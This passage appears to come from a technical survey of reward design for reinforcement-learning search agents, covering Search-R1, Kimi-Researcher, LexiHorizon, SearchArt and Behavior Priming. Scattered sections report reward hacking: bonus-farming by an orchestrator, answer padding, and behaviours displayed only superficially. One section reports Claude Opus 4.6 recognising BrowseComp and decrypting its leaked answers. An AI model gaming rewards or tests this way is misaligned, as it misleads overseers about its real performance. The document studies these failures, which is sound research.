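The agent given random passages quickly learned not to search. Training on the answer reward thus changed a decision within the trajectory, even though the reward had no term for searching. The agent scored 24.1%, a little below the 27.6% of the R1 baseline, which had no search engine. The random passages probably hurt its answers, because if searching had made no difference, the expected update to how often it searched would have been zero. The passages may have misled the agent or used up its few turns.

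With BM25, the agent learned to search more often. One test question asks which celebrated American animator's style the 1991 French film *Delicatessen* follows, and the reference answer is Terry Gilliam. The BM25 agent searched three times, got an article about delicatessen shops on the second try, and gave up. The agent with random passages answered Tim Burton without searching. The E5 agent answered correctly after two searches, but this looks like another lucky guess, because the closest thing to evidence in the printed passages is that the film's American release was "presented by Terry Gilliam".

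Jin and colleagues conclude that weak search engines produce weaker agents, but the averages above come from testing each agent with the engine it was trained on. When they swapped the engines at test time, the BM25-trained agent scored 42.4% on Bamboogle with exact E5, the same as the agent trained with exact E5. Both did far worse with BM25 (28.0% and 31.2%). On this small test set, most of the gap came from the engine used in testing. With Google, however, the E5-trained agent scored 56.0% and the BM25-trained agent 49.6%, a difference of eight questions.

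*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine during training with a language model that could write useful or noisy passages on request, and made noisy passages more common as training went on. Agents trained with a 14B model as the simulator did better than agents trained with a real search engine. However, the simulator's prompt included the reference answer, which a real search engine doesn't have.

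### Exact match against token F1

The second study of Search-R1's design, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), compared scoring answers by exact match with scoring them by token F1, which had become close to standard by then.

One of their transcripts asks when Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja. The reference answer is "12 December 1991". Suppose the agent answers "December 1991". Both metrics, as Wan and colleagues define them, first convert the texts to lower case and remove punctuation. Exact match is 0 because the day is missing. For F1, both words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. Two of the reference's three words are in the answer, so recall is 2/3. The score is

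F1 = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

Word overlap is only a rough guide to correctness. The answer "1991" is true but incomplete and gets 0.5, while "12 December 1990" is false and gets 0.67.

Xu and colleagues found that the agent trained on F1, which gives partial credit, did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when F1 was the test metric. They then tried a reward they call F1+, which subtracts 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers. All these runs used PPO, and the scores are percentages averaged over the seven test sets.

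| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| F1+ | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

With the penalties, F1 overtook exact match. But Xu and colleagues did not add the same penalties to exact match, so the table doesn't show which of the two works better with them. They also did not test the two penalties separately, so the penalty for not searching, which is a process reward, may account for much of the gain or none of it.

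The F1 agent gave slightly longer answers in early training, averaging 2.85 against 2.42 (presumably words). Sun and colleagues report the reverse. They chose F1 because exact match led to very long answers, written to increase the chance of including the correct one. Strict exact match wouldn't reward that strategy, since it gives 0 to an answer with extra words. But cover exact match only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer, and Song and colleagues saw this problem when they used it as a reward. Sun and colleagues may have used a similarly lenient check.

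### Why would an agent stop answering?

Xu and colleagues attribute the F1 agent's poor result to a collapse in training. When its score fell sharply, the share of attempts that gave any answer fell too, while accuracy among those that did stayed fairly stable. They call this answer avoidance and argue that it happens because a missing answer and a wrong answer both score 0, so the policy defaults to not answering, which is easier.

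This explanation is incomplete. Because of the tie, the reward doesn't discourage silence on questions the agent always gets wrong, but it should on other questions. For example, if answering would earn 0.4 on average and an accurate critic estimates 0.4, silence earns 0, so its advantage is −0.4 and the update makes it less likely. Exact match has the same tie and gives the agent less reason to answer, because near misses earn nothing, but the F1 run was the one that collapsed in this comparison.

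The agent may give no answer because it fails to finish. In a transcript from a different collapsed run, an agent is asked when the first Curious George book came out. It retrieves a passage that gives the date as 1941, then repeatedly writes "1941" between think tags without ever marking it as its answer. (The reference answer is 1939, so 1941 would have scored 0 anyway.) An agent stuck in such a loop would produce the same statistics as one that avoids answering. Xu and colleagues also describe this run as answer avoidance. Its reward was exact match, so the problem is not specific to F1.

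Updates can also damage good behaviour by accident. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in GRPO training modelled on Search-R1. By about step 140, roughly 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct attempt's search. Because the attempts were similar, making the wrong ones less likely could also make the correct ones less likely. The model became less confident, the updates grew larger and less stable, and eventually the model produced nonsense. This may not be what happened to the F1 agent, since Xu and colleagues trained it with PPO, which Deng and colleagues describe as comparatively stable. But it shows that an agent can lose the ability to answer without any incentive to stay silent.

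*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports another way F1 training can fail: a search agent trained only on F1 collapsed into spamming tool calls.

With the penalty, giving no answer scores −0.1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so the two no longer score the same. The penalty stabilised training, but that doesn't confirm the explanation, because the same penalty would also discourage an agent from looping until it ran out of tokens.

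### Empty reasoning that earned a reward

The Curious George run used Search-R1's original prompt, which requires reasoning between think tags. Xu and colleagues compared it with a shorter prompt that asks only for searches and an answer. The shorter prompt prevented the collapse. With exact match and PPO, it also raised the average from 40.3% to 42.2% at 7B and from 28.9% to 29.7% at 3B.

Under the original prompt, the number of think tags surged as performance collapsed. A transcript from before the collapse shows how the surge might have started. Asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs, the agent writes three think blocks containing only "Jacksonville Jaguars", "last playoff appearance" and "2007". After a search, it writes a block containing "2017", then an empty one, and answers 2017. The answer is correct, so the empty block gets credit too.

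Shortly before the collapse, the number of think tags in an attempt correlated with its reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stack tags because attempts with more tags tended to get higher rewards. This is plausible, but the correlation pools attempts at different questions, so it could also arise if the agent wrote more tags on easy questions, even if extra tags never improved an answer.

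The format reward might have prevented this collapse, though neither team tested that. Jin and colleagues' checker rejects a second block of reasoning directly after the first, so the Jaguars attempt would have lost its format credit.

### Three rewards on one small model

Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) varied only the reward and ran each setting with three random seeds. Qwen3.5-0.8B was trained with GRPO on MuSiQue questions. The three rewards were exact match, plain F1, and ReSearch's version of F1, which gives 0.1 to a completely wrong answer in the correct format. The table shows average exact match (%) over seven test sets within the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

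| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| F1 with 0.1 for format | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Exact match came last with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, a reward singled out in advance would come last with all three seeds about 4% of the time, or (1/3)³, and the chance of this happening to any of the three rewards would be about 11%. The evidence that exact match is worse is therefore only suggestive. Part of its deficit may also be a slow start, since with seed 44 the exact-match agent reached 31.8% by step 310, slightly ahead of the agent with the format term. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the test questions, which inflates all the scores.

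They suspect that exact match gave every attempt the same score in too many groups. They did not record how often this happened, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Early in training, about 4.7% of attempts were exact matches, and each group had five attempts. If all questions were equally hard, only about 21% of groups would contain both a success and a failure, and variation in difficulty would lower that share. F1 can still rank the attempts in a group when none is an exact match.

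Plain F1 did not cause answer avoidance here. With seed 44, the share of training attempts without a valid answer fell from 72% to 1% under both F1 rewards, but only to 37% under exact match. On the multi-hop tests, the exact-match agents failed to finish 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the format term. Failing to finish was their main weakness, since when they finished after two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, slightly more often than the F1 agents.

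Jayadas and colleagues think the 8,192-token limit explains this, because an attempt that hits the limit scores 0. Under F1, a finished answer often earns something even if it is imperfect. Under exact match, a finished wrong answer earns no more than an unfinished attempt. Xu and colleagues blamed the same tie for the F1 collapse, but here it hurt exact match.

F1 also did better in an earlier comparison by Song and colleagues. Their 7B base model averaged 60.6% cover exact match on three multi-hop sets after training with F1, and 39.7% after training with exact match. Almost all of the gap came from 2Wiki and Bamboogle; the HotpotQA scores were 65.4% and 62.0%. The two rewards also differed in scale, because the exact-match reward gave −1 for a wrong answer. F1 has done better in two of the three comparisons, and the cause of the collapse in the third is still unknown.

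### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

Xu and colleagues also compared three training algorithms, using exact match and the shorter prompt. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest, weights the update for each attempt by that attempt's reward, often after subtracting a baseline, and needs no critic.

| Algorithm | 7B, exact match (%) | Searches per single-search question (7B) | Searches per multi-hop question (7B) | 3B, exact match (%) |
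|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7 | 1.02 | 1.68 | 32.8 |
| PPO | 42.2 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 1.03 | 1.84 | 31.5 |

GRPO was the least stable and often collapsed, though its final scores were close to REINFORCE's. At 7B, PPO learned to search about two times regardless of the question, while the other two algorithms learned to search only once when one search was enough. At 3B, all three agents searched only once, even on multi-hop questions.

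Xu and colleagues argue that PPO's critic fails to penalise redundant searches and that GRPO's group average is noisy, whereas REINFORCE avoids both problems by using no baseline. But according to their appendix, REINFORCE did use a baseline, estimated from five sampled attempts per question. PPO sampled only one attempt per question, so it may have learned from far fewer attempts. The exact-match reward also does not penalise redundant but harmless searches, so even a perfect critic would not penalise them.

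The final system, Search-R1++, combines the shorter prompt, REINFORCE and F1+. At 7B, the prompt raised the average from 40.3% to 42.2%, REINFORCE raised it to 43.7%, and F1+ raised it to 44.2%. The new reward contributed 0.5 of the 3.9-point gain at 7B and 0.3 of the 4.2-point gain at 3B. The 40.3% baseline is the paper's own reproduction of Search-R1, which fell short of the published 43.1%.

Deng and colleagues got a larger improvement while keeping exact match as the only reward. They added a term to GRPO's training objective that discourages any drop in the probability of successful attempts. On the same seven test sets, this raised the 7B base model's score from 35.0% to 48.0% and the 7B instruct model's from 39.6% to 48.3%. Both results are higher than those of any 7B agent in either Search-R1 study. Unstable training may therefore explain some of the exact-match reward's apparent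 weakness.

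## Kimi-Researcher: outcome rewards on long web tasks, and terms for length and effort

Search-R1's agent could take only four actions per question. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that learned mainly from the same kind of reward on much longer tasks, averaging 23 reasoning steps and exploring more than 200 web addresses per task. At that length, a single score covers dozens of decisions, and unnecessary searches use a lot of compute. Moonshot therefore reduced the reward for longer attempts. In 2026, two other groups did nearly the opposite and rewarded their agents for searching more.

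### Training on attempts of fifty steps

Moonshot started from an internal version of its Kimi language model and gave it a search engine, a text-based browser and a tool for running code. It trained the model mainly with the REINFORCE algorithm.

The agent learned only from attempts generated by the current version of the model, which researchers call on-policy training. According to ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, Moonshot turned off the software that normally enforces a valid format, because it would have led the update to reinforce tokens the model had not freely chosen. Wan and colleagues give some support for on-policy training. They found that RLOO needed fewer samples than GRPO and attributed this to RLOO's on-policy updates. Moonshot also limited the influence of failed attempts to avoid entropy collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability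 on a few outputs and stops trying others.

Kimi-Researcher's reward depended on the final answer. According to an explainer on Kimi's website, the agent also lost reward for invalid tool calls and for exceeding the limits on steps or context (the text the model can take in at once). An agent that keeps everything it reads can fill its context within ten steps, and it then gets no reward, however good its searches were, because it cannot answer. Moonshot's software kept important information and discarded unneeded documents, which let attempts run past 50 steps. In an early experiment, a model trained with this software took 30% more steps and scored higher.

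### Tasks that make tools necessary

If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent can earn it from memory, so Moonshot wrote tasks that the agent could not solve, or could solve only much less efficiently, without particular tools.

Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, show one way to build such tasks. Their program starts with a simple question, such as when Michael P. Hein was born. It replaces his name with the facts that he was County Executive of Ulster County, New York, and that he allowed the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep running between Kingston and Hurley. It then makes some details vaguer, so the railroad becomes "a historic mountain railway". The answer is still Hein's date of birth, but the agent must now work out who he is before looking it up.

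A question that is too vague can have several correct answers, so Gao and colleagues check for alternatives. They also drop questions that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, can answer without tools. They produced 25,624 harder questions from 14,107 starting questions.

In *SearchArt*, Mei, Yu and colleagues (2026) also check that each question is solvable. A baseline model must fail every attempt without tools, and a stronger model must succeed at least once with tools. If no model can solve a question, its reference answer may be wrong.

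### What the rise from 8.6% to 26.9% shows

Moonshot tested its agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The score rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, the best result at the time, and Moonshot credits the gain almost entirely to RL. (In September 2026, the highest score with tools in the launch table for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1.)

The gain is large, but Moonshot gives little evidence about its cause. It does not say whether the starting model had the same tools when it scored 8.6%. If it had none, some of the gain came from the tools. Moonshot also does not disclose the model's size, the number of training tasks or the strength of the length discount, and it reports no experiment that removes a reward term. Moonshot planned to release both the starting model and the trained one, but a year later *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026)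 still listed Kimi-Researcher among the systems whose models and training procedures are largely inaccessible.

The trained agent answered 40.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. The starting model's average success rate was 8.6%, so it could have solved at most 1 − 0.914⁴ ≈ 30% of them in four attempts, and would have reached that limit only if every question were equally hard for it. Four attempts are still too few to tell whether RL gave the model new abilities or brought out existing ones.

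Moonshot highlights two behaviours that it says emerged during training. When sources conflict, the agent revises its hypotheses until it resolves the conflict. It also runs extra searches to cross-check its answers, even on questions that look simple. Later tests of emergence compare how often a behaviour occurs before and after training, but Moonshot doesn't report those frequencies for either behaviour.

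### A discount for long attempts

In a correct attempt, Moonshot reduces the reward of each turn according to how many turns follow it:

r_i = r × γ^(T − i)

Here *r* is the outcome reward, *i* is the turn's number, *T* is the total number of turns and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Moonshot does not give its value of γ, so the examples here use 0.95. The last turn always receives the full reward. In a correct attempt, the first turn receives 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 if there are 5 turns, 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63 if there are 10, and 0.95²² ≈ 0.32 if there are 23, this agent's average.

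Unlike a plain answer reward, the discounted reward discourages searches that are useless but harmless. In the perfume question, the unnecessary third search receives 0.95, while answering immediately would have received 1. The discount depends on a turn's position, not its usefulness, so the first search, which found the name Britney Spears, receives 0.86, less than the useless third. The agent can learn which searches help only because training compares different actions taken at the same point.

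The discount can also teach the agent to stop too early. Suppose the agent can answer now and be right with probability *p*, or take *k* more turns and be right with probability *q*. Continuing earns more on average only if

q × γ^k > p

With γ at 0.95, an agent that is 90% likely to be right lowers its expected reward if it makes one more search that raises its chances to 94%, since 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 0.89. If its chances are 50%, ten more turns are worthwhile only if they raise them to at least 84%, and fourteen more turns are not worthwhile even if they make the answer certain.

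The discount does much less harm when the agent has almost no idea of the answer. Raising its chances from 2% to 20% is worth twenty more turns. The risk is greatest when the agent has a plausible but unchecked answer. Moonshot reports that its agent cross-checks even simple questions, so perhaps its γ was closer to 1. At 0.99, the search that raises the chances from 90% to 94% is worth making. Comparing several values of γ would help test this, but Moonshot does not report such an experiment.

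### A bonus for effort when the answer is right

Nong and colleagues were more concerned about agents that give up. Some search engines are so sensitive to wording that an agent with the right idea may have to phrase its query several ways before the right page appears. They trained LexiHorizon, an agent based on the 9B Qwen3.5 model, with a bonus for using tools:

bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × accuracy reward

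A judge model grades the answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9 times the grade. Tool calls raise the reward for a fully correct answer from 0.9 to 0.945 after 10 calls and 1.035 after 30, and further calls add nothing. A wrong answer gets no bonus for tool calls. More calls also can't make up for a worse answer, since one graded 0.75 earns at most 0.78, less than a fully correct answer earns with no calls. Separate penalties apply to broken formatting and repeated content.

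Even a small bonus can have a large effect because the training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all 16 attempts at a question are correct, half with 10 tool calls and half with 30, their rewards differ only by the bonus, a gap of 0.09. Normalization turns that gap into advantages of −1 for the shorter attempts and +1 for the longer ones. If instead eight attempts fail, four succeed with 10 calls and four succeed with 30, the successful attempts get advantages of about +0.91 and +1.09, respectively. The bonus therefore encourages extra searches most strongly on questions the agent always gets right, even though it needs them least there.

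The table shows, in per cent, accuracy on three search benchmarks and the share of attempts that gave a valid answer. In the full version, the agent's context holds up to 128,000 tokens. It keeps all the agent's reasoning and tool calls but only the five most recent tool results.

| Version | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 87.6 |
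| Full LexiHorizon | 59.8 | 35.9 | 38.5 | 99.9 |
| Context limit halved | 22.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 67.0 |
| All tool results kept | 49.6 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |

Both altered versions kept the effort bonus, yet both did worse than the untrained model on all three benchmarks. Training with the same reward made the agent better or worse depending on how the software managed the agent's context. Nong and colleagues did not test a version without the bonus, so the bonus's effect is unknown.

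The full agent made an average of 54.9 tool calls per attempt, compared with 29.5 for the agent that kept all its tool results. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so it doesn't directly reward calls beyond that. The agent also lost evidence more often in longer searches. Nong and colleagues examined 55 attempts in which the software had removed a tool result containing evidence for the answer. The agent's reasoning had preserved the evidence in all 23 attempts with 40 or fewer calls, but in only 21 of the 32 longer ones.

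### Rewarding a middle range of lengths

Mei and colleagues discourage short and very long attempts. Their reward adds a weighted format term and a weighted turn term to the score for the final answer. With their limit of 100 turns, the turn term is 1 for attempts between 20 and 70 turns. It falls to 0 at 10 turns and at 80, and approaches −1 for the shortest and longest attempts.

The table compares the three designs, assuming one tool call per turn and a score of 0 for a wrong answer.

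| Attempt | Kimi-Researcher, first turn (γ = 0.95) | LexiHorizon, accuracy plus bonus | SearchArt, turn term before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 turns | 0.81 | 0.923 | −0.75 |
| Correct, 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.945 | 0 |
| Correct, 30 turns | 0.23 | 1.035 | 1 |
| Correct, 90 turns | 0.01 | 1.035 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 30 turns | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SearchArt's turn-count term penalises an agent for finding the right answer in only five turns. This may do little harm on SearchArt's own training questions, for which the example searches ran from 20 to 149 turns, but on easier questions it would encourage unnecessary turns. The term also rewards searches of the right length that end in wrong answers. Mei and colleagues limit this problem by training only on groups that contain both correct and wrong attempts, so length is never the only difference within a group. How often length could outweigh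 correctness depends on the term's weight, which their description of the training setup does not include.

Many attempts that ran out of context had failed because the agent kept repeating unproductive searches, not because its tools had broken. Training therefore penalised this behaviour, but it did not exclude all overlong attempts, because the agent could still learn from some of them.

After SFT and RL, SearchArt's 27B model scored 70.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Mei and colleagues measured that score themselves but used a published score of 61.0% for the starting model. They ran both models on the related BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 58.4% to 63.5%.

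On BrowseComp, the trained model's average search length rose from 34.1 turns to 37.6, and the 90th percentile rose from 81 to almost 99. The turn term penalises attempts of that length, so it probably did not cause the increase. SFT may have caused it, since the average number of tool calls fell sharply early in RL and then levelled off. Mei and colleagues report no ablation of the turn term.

### Long searches without a length term

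An agent may not need a bonus to learn to search for longer. Gao and colleagues trained ASearcher from QwQ-32B with a limit of 128 turns. They gave it a single reward at the end, based on a judge model's verdict, with no term for length or effort. By training step 200, the agent was making up to about 40 tool calls, with occasional peaks of 70.

Accuracy rose by 9.1 points to 52.8% on GAIA, by 13.4 points to 42.1% on xBench-DeepSearch, and by 12.0 points to 70.9% on Frames. A later version of the paper, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, reports 58.1%, 51.1% and 74.5% on the same benchmarks. Gao and colleagues also required the trained agent to use a minimum number of turns, and accuracy improved as they raised that minimum. This suggests that the agent sometimes stopped too early even without a discount.

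Gao and colleagues also trained 7B and 14B models, with a reward that multiplied token F1 by a format score. The 14B model learned to open web pages late in training, but the 7B model never did so successfully, even with hard questions and a generous limit. They suspect it was too weak to summarise long pages. If so, opening pages rarely led to correct answers, so training rarely rewarded it.

Long attempts also make it harder to train strictly on-policy. ASearcher's longest attempts had up to a hundred times as many tokens as its shortest, so waiting for every attempt to finish would leave many processors idle. Gao and colleagues instead update the model as soon as enough attempts are ready, so a long attempt can begin under one version of the model and end under another. Faster searches ease the problem. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with a local collection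 of pages, which cut the time an attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8. Agents trained this way did as well as agents trained on live search.

### Rewarding an agent that directs other agents

Another way to handle a long task is to divide it among several agents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a Moonshot model that can act as an orchestrator, creating sub-agents and assigning them parts of a task to work on in parallel.

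A score for the final answer is even harder to interpret here, because a correct answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent did well. The Kimi Team avoids part of the problem by training only the orchestrator and masking the fixed sub-agents' output, as Search-R1 does with retrieved text. The orchestrator's decisions still all receive the same score.

Two temporary bonuses supplement that score. One rewards creating sub-agents, because an orchestrator can otherwise learn to do everything itself. With this bonus alone, the orchestrator can hack the reward by creating many sub-agents without usefully dividing the work. The other bonus therefore rewards the share of sub-agents that finish their tasks. An orchestrator could presumably still collect both by assigning trivial tasks, but the Kimi Team gradually reduces the two weights to zero, so the reward depends only on the result by the end of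 training.

The limit on steps provides a more lasting incentive. If the orchestrator spends one step starting three sub-agents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, the Kimi Team counts 1 + 20 = 21 steps, because the slowest sub-agent determines when the result is ready. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a trivial task doesn't change the count, but splitting the 20-step task into two 10-step tasks reduces it to 11. The team also wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limit, but didn't tell the model to work in parallel. On broad searches for many items, parallel agents raised F1 from 72.8% to 79.0% and finished up to 4.5 times faster.

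### BrowseComp scores in October 2026

Parallel agents also help on BrowseComp. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k* describes the benchmark as 1,266 questions with short, easily checked answers. The table gives leading scores in per cent, with Kimi K2.5 for comparison. The Mythos 5 scores come from R&D World (2026), the GPT-6 Astra score from OpenAI, and the rest from a leaderboard that Steel.dev last checked in October 2026.

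| Model | One agent | Several agents | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 92.2 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | – | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2 | – | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | – | July 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 | February 2026 |

These scores can't be used to rank the models' training rewards, because the systems also differ in their tools, computing budgets and ways of managing context. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the agent found every answer through honest research. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web, where agents can find them. In some attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

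## Behavior Priming: do good search habits emerge from the answer reward?

The early reports of planning, reflection and checking did not include counts from before and after training. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) reports such counts. (This Jin is Jiahe Jin of Carnegie Mellon, not Bowen Jin, who led both Search-R1 studies.) RL on the answer alone nearly doubled a small model's score, but most of the good habits the paper tracked became rarer. The paper's remedy, Behavior Priming, trains the model before RL to imitate attempts that show those habits.

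### Four behaviours from 500 pairs of attempts

Jin and colleagues ran two models in the same simple search agent: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a strong Google model, and Qwen3-1.7B, a small open one. At each turn the agent could search, answer, or summarise its history to save space. They randomly selected 500 questions that Gemini got right and Qwen got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each pair of attempts, explained why one had succeeded, and listed the behaviours that seemed responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro merged these lists into four behaviours, and a manual review confirmed that they recurred in successful attempts.

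Every successful attempt came from Gemini and every failed one from Qwen, so the four behaviours may describe how Gemini works more than what makes a search succeed. Comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model would be safer, and the paper includes the numbers needed to do this. For later training, Jin and colleagues collected ten Gemini attempts per question. They report how often each behaviour appeared in a random selection of these, 40% of which were correct, and in a selection of correct ones only. The last two columns of the table follow from those shares by Bayes' rule.

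| Behaviour | What the judge looks for | Correct when present | Correct when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information verification | Compares sources, or bases conclusions explicitly on what it found | 48% | 20% |
| Authority evaluation | Notices conflicts between sources and gives more weight to reliable ones | 49% | 33% |
| Adaptive search | Narrows or broadens its queries in response to earlier results | 41% | 39% |
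| Error recovery | Admits that a query or plan has failed and changes course | 31% | 45% |

Even among Gemini's own attempts, those with verification succeeded more often, as did those that involved weighing authority, though the difference was smaller. Adapting the search made almost no difference, and attempts with error recovery succeeded less often than those without. An agent can recover only after going wrong, which happens more often on hard questions, so the lower success rate doesn't make recovery a bad habit. It does mean that rewarding correct answers won't necessarily make recovery more common.

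Gemini 2.5 Flash also measured how often the behaviours appeared, marking each one as present or absent in each attempt. A single instance at any turn counted as present, so longer attempts had more chances to qualify. Across four models and three benchmarks, the models that showed the behaviours more often also scored higher, though stronger models differ in many other ways.

### What training on answers did to the habits

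Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 300 training steps, with eight attempts per question. A judge model gave each attempt 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the agent on WebWalkerQA, the text-only questions of GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam. Each behaviour column in the table gives the percentage of attempts that showed that behaviour, and the score is the average accuracy on the three benchmarks.

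| Qwen3-1.7B | Verification | Authority | Adaptive search | Error recovery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.3 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 7.7 |
| RL on answers | 25.2 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| RL with a bonus for behaviours | 67.3 | 50.8 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 9.2 |

(The score of 13.9 is from the main results, which put the answer-trained model at 11.7 on GAIA. The table of behaviours has 16.3 for what appears to be the same model, which would make the average 15.4.)

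Three of the four behaviours became rarer, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the model does not develop them by itself. Error recovery fell the most, but it could also have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes. The judge had instructions to mark a behaviour as absent if the task gave no occasion for it. RL also taught the model to write valid actions within 20 training steps, which removed one common kind of mistake.

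Telling these readings apart requires deliberately putting the agent in a bad position. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that write code or play FrozenLake, a grid game. They inserted a wrong action and compared what Qwen3-4B did next before and after GRPO training. The trained model chose the better action in 67.3% of cases in coding and 65.7% in the game. It also went on to succeed more often from the same position, in 38.5% of cases in coding and 51.3% in the game, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the untrained model. On a general sample of turns, its choices were slightly worse on average than the untrained model's.

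So RL on outcomes can strengthen recovery even if the number of recoveries falls. Nobody has run this test on the 1.7B search agent, so we don't know whether RL strengthened its recovery. Recovery also requires enough turns. With a quarter of the usual turns, Zhu and colleagues' trained model solved fewer tasks than the untrained one in both coding (29.2% against 34.0%, with eight tries at each task) and the game (28.7% against 30.3%). With all the usual turns, it led by almost 11 percentage points in each. Zhu and colleagues removed most of this weakness without changing the reward, by varying the turn limit from question to question during training and telling the model how many turns remained.

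Bad search habits can also persist under the answer reward. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on exact match and looked for three faults: not searching at all, repeating a query word for word, and sending a malformed or empty query. At 3B, 23.4% of attempts had at least one fault. Those attempts were correct 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the rest, and the gap was wider at 7B. The faults probably don't cause the whole gap, because a hard question can make an agent more likely both to repeat queries and to answer wrongly. The faults also accounted for a minority of the searches that failed to find the answer, 33% at 3B and 20% at 7B.

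### A bonus for each displayed behaviour

If the answer reward doesn't make the habits more common, a designer could pay for them directly. Jin and colleagues tried this:

R = R_answer + 0.1 × N

where N is the number of the four behaviours that appear in the attempt. All four became much more common, as the last row of the table above records. The average score was 9.2, not far above the untrained model's 7.7. On WebWalkerQA the bonus wiped out the gain from RL entirely: the model scored 15.4, where plain RL had taken it from 15.3 to 26.1.

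GRPO's normalisation can magnify a small bonus, as in LexiHorizon's case, which may explain how this one did so much damage. A wrong answer with all four behaviours earns 0.4 and a correct answer with none earns 1, so a correct answer always earns more. But suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, four of them show every behaviour and four show none. The rewards are 0.4 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be with a bonus of 0.01 per behaviour. With the answer reward alone, this group would teach the model nothing, but the bonus teaches it to show the behaviours even though they didn't lead to a correct answer. A model that is right 7.7% of the time would get all eight attempts wrong in at least half of its groups.

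Jin and colleagues call the result reward hacking, in which the model imitates the behaviours superficially without achieving their purpose. That fits the numbers, although the arithmetic above suggests that the training signal for style may have outweighed the signal for correct answers. In either case, wrong answers could earn the bonus. Limiting it to correct answers, as LexiHorizon does with its bonus for tool calls, would have left the groups with eight wrong answers neutral.

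Wang and colleagues had more success with a reward for what the search found. They trained the agent in two stages. In the first, it earned a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contained the reference answer, regardless of its own answer. In the second, the reward depended only on its answer. With the 3B model, the share of faulty attempts fell from 23.4% to 7.0%, and the share that retrieved the answer rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. The two-stage agents also answered more accurately than agents trained in one stage, including those rewarded for retrieval and answers at once. String matching is a crude test, as the study of Search-R1's retrieval bonus showed, but an agent can't pass it just by claiming to have checked its sources.

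### Imitating good habits before RL

For Behavior Priming, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the small model only on Gemini attempts that showed all four behaviours, then ran the same RL with the answer reward. They compared this with fine-tuning on random Gemini attempts and on correct ones. Every version used about 20,000 Gemini turns, so versions with longer attempts used fewer attempts.

| Attempts imitated before RL | Turns per attempt | Score before RL | Score after RL |
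|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random | 4.6 | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers | 3.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours | 6.8 | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four, only wrong answers | 7.6 | 9.3 | 23.5 |
| All four, only correct answers | 5.9 | 11.3 | 23.6 |

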